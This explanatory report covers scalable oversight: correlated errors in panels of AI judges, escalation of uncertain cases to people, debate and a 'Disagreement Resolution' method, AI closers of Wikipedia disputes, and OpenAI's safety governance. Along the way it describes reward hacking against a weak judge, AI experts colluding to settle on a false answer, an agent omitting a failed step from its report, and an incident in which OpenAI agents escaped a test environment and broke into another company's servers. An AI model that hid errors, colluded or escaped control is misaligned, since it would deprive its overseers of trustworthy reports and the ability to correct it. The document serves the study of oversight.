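Mistakes in the answer keys could explain part of this trend. If a question's official answer is wrong, two excellent models will both give the true answer and be marked as making the same error. As a model makes fewer real errors, such questions make up a larger share of its apparent ones.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on four tasks. For three of the tasks, 100 people had answered each question, and Kohli treated the majority's answer as correct. In two of these, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, they chose which of two events better explains a situation. Only the fourth task, choosing the better of two chatbot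 answers, had a fixed answer key.

| Task | Effective votes (of nine) | Panel right | Best single judge right | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the sentence follow? (first set) | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Does the sentence follow? (second set) | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Which event explains it better? | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Which chatbot answer is better? | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

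Because the judges shared errors, a panel of nine was never equivalent to more than two and a half independent judges. Changing the wording of the instructions made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Weighting the votes also helped little, and the best reliable method recovered only about 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. One well-known method estimates each judge's reliability from how often it agrees with the others, which works badly when they agree on mistakes. On the first task, it was less accurate than a simple majority vote.

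Panels can still be useful despite these results. In an earlier study that Kohli discusses, Verga and colleagues found that panels of small, varied models did better than one large judge. A developer usually doesn't know in advance which judge is best, and on the first task the panel beat its average member by more than four percentage points. A panel therefore protects against picking a bad judge, but a developer with enough cases to identify the best judge may do as well or better with that judge alone.

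Some of the shared errors on the first three tasks may also be differences of interpretation. The nine judges called sentences contradictory more readily than the crowd did, and Kohli counts this as an error even where a sizable minority of people agreed with the judges. But even on questions where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the panel was worth only 2.7 votes.

More recent models also often agree with each other. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same verdict on 82% of comparisons between research ideas, while two people did so on 44%. Most of the difference came from comparisons where one judge declared a tie and the other chose a winner. Opposite preferences were rare, at about 7% for the models and 10% for the people. Nobody knows which ideas were better, so the models' agreement may reflect correct judgments rather than shared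 errors.

### What "uninvolved" can mean for a model

An AI judge that never touched the customer database passes Wikipedia's test for being uninvolved, even if it has the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) as the agent that moved the records. But if the agent left out the failed trial restore because it classed the step as unimportant, a judge with the same weights will probably do the same. The test for AI judges needs to check how similar the judge is to the agent, as well as whether the judge took part in the work.

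Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark 39 models' answers to difficult questions without giving the judges an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for each model's accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. In a multiple-choice version with known answers, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama 51%. The study shows only a correlation. Proving that resemblance causes the higher marks would require making a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

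A judge can overrate related models because it makes the same mistakes, even if it doesn't recognize or prefer their answers. In a simpler test, Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Whenever the judge and another model made the same mistake, the judge marked it as correct. This inflated the scores of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own company. The judge also underrated models better than itself, because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own were wrong. That is a particular problem for scalable oversight, where the system under review may be more capable than its judge.

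Using a judge from another company, much as Wikipedia would use another editor, helps less than it seems to. The three most similar pairs on Kohli's panel all came from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the closest. When he kept only the best model from each of the seven companies, the effective number of votes fell from 2.2 to 1.9, because the best models failed on the same hard questions. Companies train their models on much of the same public text, and some use other companies' models to produce training data, so models from different companies can still make similar errors.

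A developer can measure involvement more directly by giving the agent's model and each candidate judge a few hundred past cases with known answers and counting how often both fail on the same ones. It could then exclude the judges whose failures overlap most with the agent's. Kohli's estimates became stable after about 200 cases. The cases have to resemble the work under review, because two models might fail on different trivia questions but overlook the same omissions in a log.

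Adding a person to a panel may help more than adding another model. Kohli estimated that panels of people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the three tasks with 100 human answers each, about twice as many as the AI panels. He treated the people as interchangeable and measured their errors against the majority of the same crowd, so the comparison is rough. Whether panels that mix people and models keep this advantage is still unknown.

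### Deciding which cases a person should see

People can't review every case, so a developer needs a rule for choosing which cases to send them. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a rule with a statistical guarantee. Its AI judges compared pairs of AI-written texts and predicted which one people would prefer.

The method begins by estimating how confident a judge should be. Asking the model to state its confidence works poorly. When GPT-4 Turbo compared chatbot answers, its stated confidence differed from its actual rate of agreement with people by about 22 percentage points on average. Jung and colleagues instead showed the model five choices that one person had made, asked it to judge using those as examples, and repeated this with other people's choices. They treated disagreement among these simulated annotators as a sign of low confidence. This reduced the average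 gap to under 10 points. The gap was still only 11 points when they replaced the people's choices with random ones, so asking several times with varied examples seems to matter more than imitating real people.

Next, the developer sets a threshold λ, and the judge decides only the cases where its confidence is at least λ. The aim is that

P(judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the rate of disagreement the developer will tolerate. To find λ, Jung and colleagues took about 500 cases that people had already judged. They started with a very strict threshold and lowered it step by step. At each step they calculated how high the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be, given the number of cases checked, and they stopped before this upper limit passed α.

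Suppose α is 10%. At a strict threshold, the judge decides 200 of the 500 cases and disagrees with people on 12, or 6%. The upper limit on that rate, at 90% confidence, is 8.8%, which is below α, so the threshold is safe. At a looser threshold, the judge decides 260 cases and disagrees on 21, or 8.1%. That rate is also below α, but its upper limit is 10.7%, so the developer keeps the stricter threshold.

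The target was 90% agreement in 1,000 trials on summaries of online posts. The full method, which includes this safety margin, met the target in 91% of trials, while GPT-4 Turbo with a threshold based on the observed rate alone met it in 48%.

Finally, the judges form a chain. A small, cheap model judges each case first and passes it to a stronger one if its confidence is too low, and so on. In the trials on summaries, the two cheaper models made more than half of the decisions. The models tested are now very old, but the method works with any judge that can give a confidence score.

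When even the strongest judge is unsure, the method gives no verdict. With the 90% target, this happened in 44% of cases, and a developer that needs an answer would have to send them to human reviewers. A lower target leaves fewer cases for reviewers but allows more mistakes.

The cases that reach people will also be harder than average for people. On conversations with chatbots, human annotators agreed with the annotators' majority 90% of the time on cases the AI judges decided, but only 82% of the time on cases the judges left undecided. These cases include many of the contested judgments, so the last step should be an adjudication procedure rather than one reviewer whose answer automatically stands.

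### Confident errors that nobody escalates

A developer can send a case to a person when a judge is unsure or the panel splits. Neither happens if every judge confidently makes the same mistake. If all five judges approve the report with the omitted step because they read "dishonest" too narrowly, no person will look at it.

In Kohli's first task, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 questions and wrong on 29 of those, or 9.1%. If they had erred independently, about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts would have been wrong. If the developer sent the other 681 questions to people who always gave the right answer, accuracy would rise from 72% to 97%. But those people would have to answer two-thirds of the questions, and the 29 unanimous mistakes would remain.

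Jung and colleagues' guarantee limits the rate of confident errors but doesn't show which confident judgments are wrong. It also covers agreement with people rather than truth. If the people who labeled the 500 cases didn't notice that steps were omitted, a judge that misses the same omissions will appear correct.

The guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble the labeled ones. It still held when Jung and colleagues tested it on texts from models that had not appeared in the labeled cases. An agent that learns from the judges' approval would be a harder test, because a growing share of its remaining mistakes would be ones the judges miss. Bowkis and colleagues make the same argument about human reviewers. The developer of such an agent would need new labels after each round of training.

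Having people recheck a random sample of the unanimous verdicts would reveal these errors more reliably than asking more judges or demanding more confidence. If 9.1% of the verdicts are wrong, 30 checks will find at least one error 94% of the time. If only 1% are wrong, a 94% chance of finding one takes nearly 300 checks. A developer should therefore sample most heavily where an unnoticed error would do the most harm.

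### When the rule splits the panel

Sometimes judges disagree because the rule supports more than one reading. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had three AI judges decide whether 5,000 responses by OpenAI's models complied with the company's Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. Claude 4 Sonnet found problems in 48% of the responses, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found problems in about 36%. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the responses. Agreement among all three was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

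In one of these cases, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model wrote one. The judge o3 accepted it because everything in it was true. Claude objected that leaving out two well-established theories broke the requirement of factual accuracy. As with the agent's omitted step, the judges disagreed because the rule leaves it unclear whether an omission can be a falsehood.

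Zhang and colleagues concluded that most of the disagreements came from different readings of the rules, not from judges overlooking something. No judge was consistently the strictest. In a case about loan decisions, o3 objected to a missing disclaimer, while Claude saw no problem. The researchers wrote the requests to set two values against each other, so judges would probably agree more often on ordinary conversations.

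The models that have to follow the rules also disagree where the rules are weak. When five OpenAI models gave very different answers to a request, the panel found that all five broke the spec in 9.7% of cases, compared with 0.7% when their answers were similar. Some of these requests put two rules in direct conflict. For example, a model should assume users mean well, but it should also withhold dangerous information. If someone asks for such information and says it is for research, either answer may break a rule. A human reviewer can settle that case by picking one answer, but the next panel will still disagree about similar requests.

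A developer can find out whether the rule is the problem by asking the judges again with different instructions for reading it. A study by He and colleagues compared narrow readings with broad ones and found that the five models tested usually leaned toward the broad reading, though this varied with the rule. If all five judges on a panel call the agent's report honest under a narrow reading of "dishonest" and dishonest under a broad one, a sixth judge would not help settle the question, and the developer should send it to whoever wrote the rule.

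Rewriting a rule can remove nearly all the disagreement about how to apply it, but it can also change what the rule requires. He and colleagues started with a rule that a response must "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. Their system changed this to a rule that a response must not promote or condone them, and average entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027. The new rule is easier to apply because it requires less. For example, a soup recipe clearly meets the new rule because it doesn't condone torture, but it doesn't oppose torture as the original rule required. Most of the seven people who compared the two versions saw no substantial change in meaning, yet He and colleagues warn that greater consistency does not guarantee the result the rule's author intended.

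So the rule's author should approve any new wording, ideally after seeing a few cases that the change would decide differently.

### AI models as closers

AI models that can summarize a long Wikipedia discussion might also be suited to closing it. Most tests of this so far have asked models to predict what human closers decided.

In *WiDe-analysis*, Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke asked GPT-4o to predict which of eight outcomes a deletion discussion on the English Wikipedia had reached. Given a few examples, it was right 77% of the time, while always answering "delete" would have been right 54% of the time. Averaged over the eight outcomes, so that rare ones counted as much as common ones, its score was only 0.45 out of 1. RoBERTa-Large, a much smaller model trained on thousands of past discussions, scored 0.58.

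The small model recognized 92% of the deletions but only 31% of the discussions that ended in "no consensus", which are the ones an overseer would most want help with. When the researchers hid the participants' bolded votes, the model recognized only 41% of the "keep" outcomes, down from 74%. It had apparently relied on the votes, which a closer is not supposed to count.

*Wikipedia is Not a Dictionary, Delete!* (Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke, 2025) extended the work to other languages and to Wikipedia's sister projects. "No consensus" on the English Wikipedia remained very hard to predict. When it was the right answer, the model chose "no consensus", "keep" and "delete" almost equally often. Training on one community's decisions did not always help with another's. A model trained on Wikipedia's discussions did very badly on those of Wikiquote, a collection of quotations, even when it only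 had to choose between keeping and deleting.

Applying a policy is harder for models than predicting an outcome. *Seeing Like an AI* (2024) tested whether models could tell which edits broke Wikipedia's neutrality policy. They were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some models flagged bias too often and others too rarely. When the models rewrote biased text, they removed 79% of the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed, but also made many changes that the editors had not. Members of the public nevertheless tended to find the AI versions more neutral. Outsiders could therefore approve of an AI closer's ruling that editors reject as a misreading of their policy.

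Models have improved a great deal since these tests, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. Wikipedia's editors have remained cautious. In August 2025 they rejected Jimmy Wales's proposal to use AI in reviewing draft articles, after ChatGPT misidentified policies and recommended sources that did not exist, according to Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Reject Founder's AI Review Proposal* (2025). The English Wikipedia also prohibits generative AI in talk page discussions, according to *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*. If AI models had written half the arguments in a discussion, even a perfect AI closer would have trouble weighing them.

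Recognizing agreement is a different skill from closing a dispute. *Finding Common Ground* (2025) describes an AI judge that reads a simulated meeting and detects whether the participants agree. The judge does this well but does not check whether their points are accurate or relevant. In the chemical spill dispute, such a judge could report the 14 to 9 split but would not identify which comments a closer should set aside.

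A better test would be to change the discussion and see whether the ruling changes. A good closer's ruling should stay the same if researchers add ten comments from people who just dislike the paragraph, but it should change if they add one comment showing that the newspaper coverage never existed. This test is much easier to run on AI closers than on people, who would remember the first version of the discussion when they read the second. Experienced Wikipedia closers could also rate the written reasons for each ruling, without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them.

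## Letting AI experts settle their disagreement before a judge rules

A Wikipedia closer reads a discussion that other people have already had, whereas in debate, a method of scalable oversight, the discussion is held to help the judge. Two capable AI models defend opposing answers before a weaker judge, either a person or another AI model, who then picks a winner. The judge may be able to follow an argument about an answer even if they could not check the answer alone.

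A newer method lets the two models try to settle the dispute before the judge rules. It beat debate in its main test, but the judge accepted almost everything the models agreed on, including many wrong answers.

### How debate could help a weaker judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training AI systems through debate. Two debaters see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A judge then decides which of them gave the most useful true information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

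"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing a vacation. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob replies with Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Strong debaters go straight to the deciding point, so the judge never has to compare everything about the two places. A debater who drops an argument for a new one loses, so Alice could not have responded to Bali by suggesting Hawaii.

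In this version, both debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to lie. Many later experiments assign the debaters opposite answers, which forces one of them to defend a false answer.

A dishonest debater might still win with an argument so complicated that an equally capable opponent cannot find the flaw in a reasonable time. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial solution. Suppose a debater, Alice, says that two-thirds of the papers in a field support her conclusion, but fewer than half do. She must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers. If her opponent, Bob, checks a random paper from those she counts as support, he has at least a one in four chance of catching a false claim (1/6 ÷ 2/3). But if she claims only 50 papers out of 99, a single false claim could overturn her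 majority, and Bob might have to check all 50.

Their rules therefore let Bob win by showing that Alice's argument depends too heavily on single pieces of evidence. With that rule, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. But the proof assumes that human judgment gives one fixed answer to each small question, so it doesn't cover questions that competent people answer differently.

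Bowkis and colleagues warn that human judgment of fuzzy tasks can be systematically flawed. They add that debate has no good way to combine pieces of evidence that share a weakness. Ten experiments that all rely on the same faulty test may provide little more evidence than one, even if a debater can defend each separately.

### Where debate has helped

People have benefited from debate more consistently than AI judges have. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about little-known scientific and technological developments, and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but hearing one adviser argue for one answer did not help. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9%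 to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps an AI judge. One model solved a coding or logic problem, and a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them. Further rounds of rebuttal had no measurable benefit. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the conditions make sense, since a judge learns little from a critic that knows no more than it does.

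Debate can also make training more reliable. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model's approval as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so approval rose while accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked slightly higher (74.7% compared with 72.6%) and did not collapse afterwards. But the researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words or fewer. In early trials without a limit, its critiques kept getting longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favored long answers.

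Human judges have similar weaknesses. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), they sided with a debater whose case contained a cognitive bias in 121 of 196 judgments. Judges who looked for inconsistencies sided with that debater in only two of eight judgments, which is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

### Looking for the crux

If a judge can't tell a sound argument from one that is merely persuasive, it may help to give the judge fewer arguments to choose between. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Disagreement Resolution, which borrows an idea from human mediation, in which the parties look for the crux of their dispute. A crux is the disputed premise, step of reasoning or smaller question that causes the disagreement.

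1. Two expert models answer a question separately and give their reasons.
2. If the answers differ, each expert reads the other's reasoning, lists every point of conflict and says who has the stronger argument on each.
3. Each expert then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and rates its confidence as low, medium or high.
4. The experts repeat this until they agree, for up to five turns.
5. The judge reads the result. If the experts agree, the judge confirms or overrides their answer. If they don't, the judge chooses between the answers that remain or rejects both.

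One test question asked for the correct intermediate result in making 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each exactly once. GPT-4o answered 6, and Claude Sonnet 4 answered 3/7, based on the solution (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. In a debate on the question, GPT-4o defended its answer with 3 × 7 + 3 = 24, which leaves out a 7. The crux is whether a solution uses all four numbers, which even a weak judge can check by counting.

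A dispute can end in three ways: the experts agree on the right answer, they agree on the wrong one (which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap), or they remain split.

### Better than debate, but not always better than one expert

Jiang and colleagues used multiple-choice questions from three difficult benchmarks: GPQA (graduate-level science), SuperGPQA (285 graduate disciplines) and Humanity's Last Exam (more than 100 subjects). They tested two pairs of experts and kept the 620 cases where exactly one expert in a pair was right at the start. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, were right only about 20% of the time on their own. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

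| Experts | Stronger expert alone | Judge reads separate arguments | Judge reads a debate | Disagreement Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.4 | 59.3 | 52.2 | 56.5 |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 64.9 | 54.6 | 46.3 | 67.6 |
| Both pairs | 64.6 | 57.0 | 49.2 | 62.1 |

Disagreement Resolution beat debate by 12.9 points on average, but debate was a weak baseline. Exactly one expert was right each time, so choosing between them at random would have been right half the time, slightly more often than the judges were after a debate. Always believing the stronger expert would have beaten both debate and Disagreement Resolution. Similarly, *SLMJury* (2026) reports that no discussion among small AI judges was more accurate than its best member alone.

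A developer often doesn't know which expert is stronger on a new kind of case, so Jiang and colleagues repeated the test on questions where each expert was right about half the time. Disagreement Resolution beat debate in 11 of 12 conditions and averaged 59%, whereas either expert alone would have scored about 50%. So the discussion seems to add something beyond identifying the stronger expert.

In the main test, the method clearly beat debate in all six combinations of benchmark and judge when the experts were GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2, but in only two when they were GPT-4o and Claude, both with the weaker judge, Gemma. In two other combinations with GPT-4o and Claude, the method gained less than four points. Debate did better in the remaining two, SuperGPQA with GPT-4o-mini as judge (68.3% to 64.7%) and Humanity's Last Exam with Gemma (44.3% to 37.5%). On Humanity's Last Exam, the judges scored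 about 57% when they read GPT-4o's and Claude's arguments separately, much better than after either kind of discussion.

Jiang and colleagues report the share of each kind of move, and these shares suggest why the pairs differed. A useful discussion should make experts give up wrong answers more often than right ones. The table, calculated from these shares, shows how often each expert switched answers in a turn.

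| Expert | Switched when its answer was right | Switched when its answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

GPT-4o conceded to almost any argument, good or bad, so its agreement gave the judge almost no information. Kimi K2 was much more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one. These models are now old, but a developer can make the same table for any expert it plans to use if it has past cases with known answers.

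### When settling first beats debating

Let *T* be the share of disputes that end with both experts right, *F* the share that end with both wrong, and *S* the share that remain split. Let *q* be the judge's chance of choosing correctly between two answers. If the judge accepts every agreement, and we ignore other small errors by the judge, then Jiang and colleagues' formula for accuracy simplifies to

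accuracy ≈ *T* + *qS*.

Suppose *T* is 0.5, *S* is 0.3 and *q* is 0.6. Accuracy is then 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.68. In a debate neither expert may change its answer, so the judge decides every case and accuracy is 0.6. But if *T* is 0.35, accuracy falls to 0.35 + 0.18 = 0.53, and debate is more accurate.

A general condition follows from this comparison. It is an original derivation and not a result from Jiang and colleagues' paper. If *q* is the same in both settings, Disagreement Resolution wins when

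*T* + *qS* > *q*.

Subtracting *qS* from both sides gives *T* > *q*(1 − *S*). Since 1 − *S* equals *T* + *F*, the condition becomes

*T* / (*T* + *F*) > *q*.

In words, the share of agreements that are correct must exceed the judge's chance of choosing correctly. In the first example, 0.5/0.7, or 71%, of the agreements are correct, which is more than the judge's 60%. In the second, only half are. The share of disputes that stay split affects how much better one method is than the other, but not which one is better.

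The assumption about *q* is probably too generous to the new method. Experts are likely to settle the easier disputes, which are also easier for the judge. If the judge is right on 66% of the disputes that the experts would settle and 46% of the rest, its overall accuracy is still 60%. But the experts' agreements now have to be correct more than 66% of the time for the new method to do better, because the two methods differ only in those cases.

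The condition also explains why better judges gain less. A better judge raises *q* but doesn't make the experts' agreements more accurate. When Jiang and colleagues ranked three judges of GPT-4o and Claude by ability, the new method raised the weakest judge's score by 6.3 points on average and lowered the other two judges' scores by 3.7 and 2.8 points.

Jiang and colleagues prove that the method beats debate if the judge is weak enough and the experts' confidence matches their accuracy closely enough. They show that the method's accuracy is at least about 1 − 8*β*, where *β* is the average squared gap between an expert's confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 if the expert was right and 0 if the expert was wrong. But in their experiment they counted "high" confidence as 0.75 and "low" as 0.25, so *β* could not be less than 0.0625. The guaranteed accuracy was therefore at most about 50%,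 no better than a coin toss.

### When both experts agree on the wrong answer

The experts agreed in 607 of the 619 cases they completed, and GPT-4o-mini accepted 605 of those agreements, although it was allowed to override them. The method's accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on how often the experts agreed on the right answer. When GPT-4o and Claude discussed questions from Humanity's Last Exam, about 60% of their disputes ended with both giving the wrong answer, even though one had started with the right one.

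The experts' confidence would not have helped the judge much in spotting wrong answers. An expert that always reported high confidence would have an average squared gap of 0.06 when right and 0.56 when wrong. GLM-4.6 scored about 0.07 and 0.54, so it was roughly as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

Groups of models that discuss a question and then vote can also end up agreeing on a wrong answer. In *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), three different models discussed professional and academic questions over four rounds. Of the 1,963 questions on which the models disagreed at first, 23.9% ended in unanimous wrong answers. The rate was 12% in mathematics and 35% in law.

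*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of discussion from that of extra thinking time by comparing groups of AI agents that read each other's answers with groups whose members reconsidered alone. Reading each other's answers increased the rate of unanimous wrong answers by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points. After twelve rounds, three agents that read each other's answers were equivalent to barely more than one independent vote, while three that reconsidered alone were equivalent to about two. The agents were copies of the same small model, so a more varied group might stay more independent.

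Carro and colleagues found that in panels of similar AI judges, a lone judge with the right answer switched to the majority's wrong answer more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer switched to the majority's right one. In panels of different models, this pattern reversed.

An expert's stated reasons for switching may not be what changed its answer. When Batra and colleagues' models changed their answers after reading the others, they had already settled on the new answer before writing any reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with 22% when they changed answers while thinking alone. *Silent Dissent* (2026) looked inside four models that had given in to a unanimous wrong majority and found that they still represented the premise behind their original answer, so an expert that concedes may have changed only what it says.

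A developer can have a person review the unanimous answers that look least certain. Wang and colleagues asked each model to give a probability for every possible answer, averaged the results, and used questions with known answers to set a cutoff. If more than one answer passed the cutoff, a person would decide. In their main test, this caught 81.9% of the unanimous wrong answers but also sent 31.9% of the unanimous right ones to people. Based on their counts, people would review about 1,600 of the 4,020 unanimous answers, and the error rate would be 4.3% among the rest, compared with 14.6% among all unanimous answers. A simpler rule, which sent a case to a person whenever the top answer's average probability was below 95%, worked nearly as well. In law, the main method saved little work because it sent nearly everything to people.

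### Experts who share an error or collude

Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts follow instructions and reason reliably. They say that debate and their own method, Disagreement Resolution, are similarly vulnerable to a fundamentally dishonest expert, but Disagreement Resolution seems more vulnerable. Suppose one expert wants to protect the agent that left the failed restore out of its report. In a debate, an honest opponent keeps objecting until the end, so the judge at least hears the objection. In Disagreement Resolution, the opponent may give in, and the judge will then see two experts in agreement and probably accept their answer.

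The researchers came closest to testing a dishonest expert when they told one expert to flatter the other and push for quick agreement. Accuracy on the 126 GPQA questions hardly changed. But they did not tell that expert to defend a particular false answer, as a dishonest expert would.

If both experts are dishonest, they can disagree at first for show and then settle on a false answer. Debate rewards each expert for exposing the other's lies, but Disagreement Resolution does not. Jiang and colleagues did not train their experts, but training could make this problem worse. If a developer rewarded both experts whenever the judge approved their answer, they could earn the reward by agreeing on almost anything.

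Honest experts can also be wrong together, because models often make the same mistakes. If both start with the same wrong answer, there is no dispute to resolve. Jiang and colleagues left such cases out of their experiment, so its 62.1% figure doesn't show how often the method would miss a shared error. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats shared errors and conformity as separate causes of false consensus. Choosing experts that fail on different cases reduces shared errors, and recording their answers before the discussion, as careful graders do, reveals conformity.

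### Wikipedia's rule about discussing first

Wikipedia's editors have to discuss most disputes with each other before they call in outsiders. This saves the outsiders time, and a good discussion gives them a clearer question to settle. Larry Sanger proposed that the parties first agree on what they disagree about, which is very close to looking for a crux.

However, agreement between Wikipedia editors is usually better evidence than agreement between AI experts. An editor who has defended a paragraph for a week doesn't like to give it up, so a concession suggests that the other side had a good argument. GPT-4o, by contrast, conceded as readily when it was right as when it was wrong. Other editors can also read a talk page and object to what two people have settled there. The Croatian administrators avoided such objections by settling matters in private channels, and two AI experts also face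 none if nobody else reads their discussion.

Jiang and colleagues tested only questions with a known answer. In a contested judgment, finding the crux may be more useful than reaching agreement. Suppose two AI experts disagree about whether the agent's report was dishonest. If the crux is whether the error message reached the agent, somebody can rerun the step to check. If the crux is whether "dishonest" covers omissions, one expert could adopt the other's reading and end the dispute. But the rule would be no clearer, and the next pair might settle on the opposite reading. The experts should be free to adopt each other's view of the facts, but if they disagree about what a rule means, they should report the disagreement to whoever has the authority to change the rule.

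## Disputed safety judgments inside AI developers, and a procedure for them

When overseers disagree about what a rule means, someone with authority over the rule has to decide. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release. Others advise and object, and the board can reverse the decision, but nobody outside the company and its board has a vote.

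### Who decides at OpenAI

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has the most detailed rules. Staff test a model before its release and send the Safety Advisory Group one report on what it can do and another on its safeguards. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes. Its chair makes the final decision when the group needs one. The company's leaders appoint the chair and the members, who serve one-year terms.

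The chief executive or designee then decides, with or without the group's participation. Under the framework, the group cannot "filibuster". This stops a few advisers from blocking a release by never finishing their review, but it also means that the group provides no safeguard while it is undecided. A committee of the board can review decisions and demand reports.

Staff must document the group's decision and reasoning, and employees can request a summary, with limits for highly sensitive information. The documentation rules do not cover a minority's reasons, so a recommendation that split the group five to four may look unanimous to the chief executive.

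OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, adds a useful requirement. When the company accepts a model's remaining risk, it must record its justification and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. The editors who closed the discussion on the Anti-Defamation League similarly explained what would earn the League a better rating.

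OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* lets any employee dissent but gives them no vote on the decision. It tells staff that disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong, but asks them to speak up about safety and promises to protect those who do so in good faith from retaliation. Review by outsiders is mostly optional. OpenAI works with outside testers if it judges that a release warrants it, and the advisory group may ask independent experts for an opinion.

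OpenAI has added to these rules since July 2026, when its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document. The advisory group may examine the judgments staff make at each stage.

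In September, OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior by its models. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, released with them, explains how the company will disclose such cases. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and if staff disagree about publishing it, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

OpenAI also wants safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a risk is acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but describes full safety cases as something to build towards. Safety cases would help with disputes because a reviewer who disagrees can point to the premise that fails instead of objecting to the whole conclusion.

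Other developers' rules differ. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists internal and external oversight among the elements that developers' policies share, but notes that each policy is unique. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision together, and staff could report breaches anonymously. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since.

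### Three dismissals with two explanations

In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports both sides. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and gave no further details.

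Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He wrote that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job.

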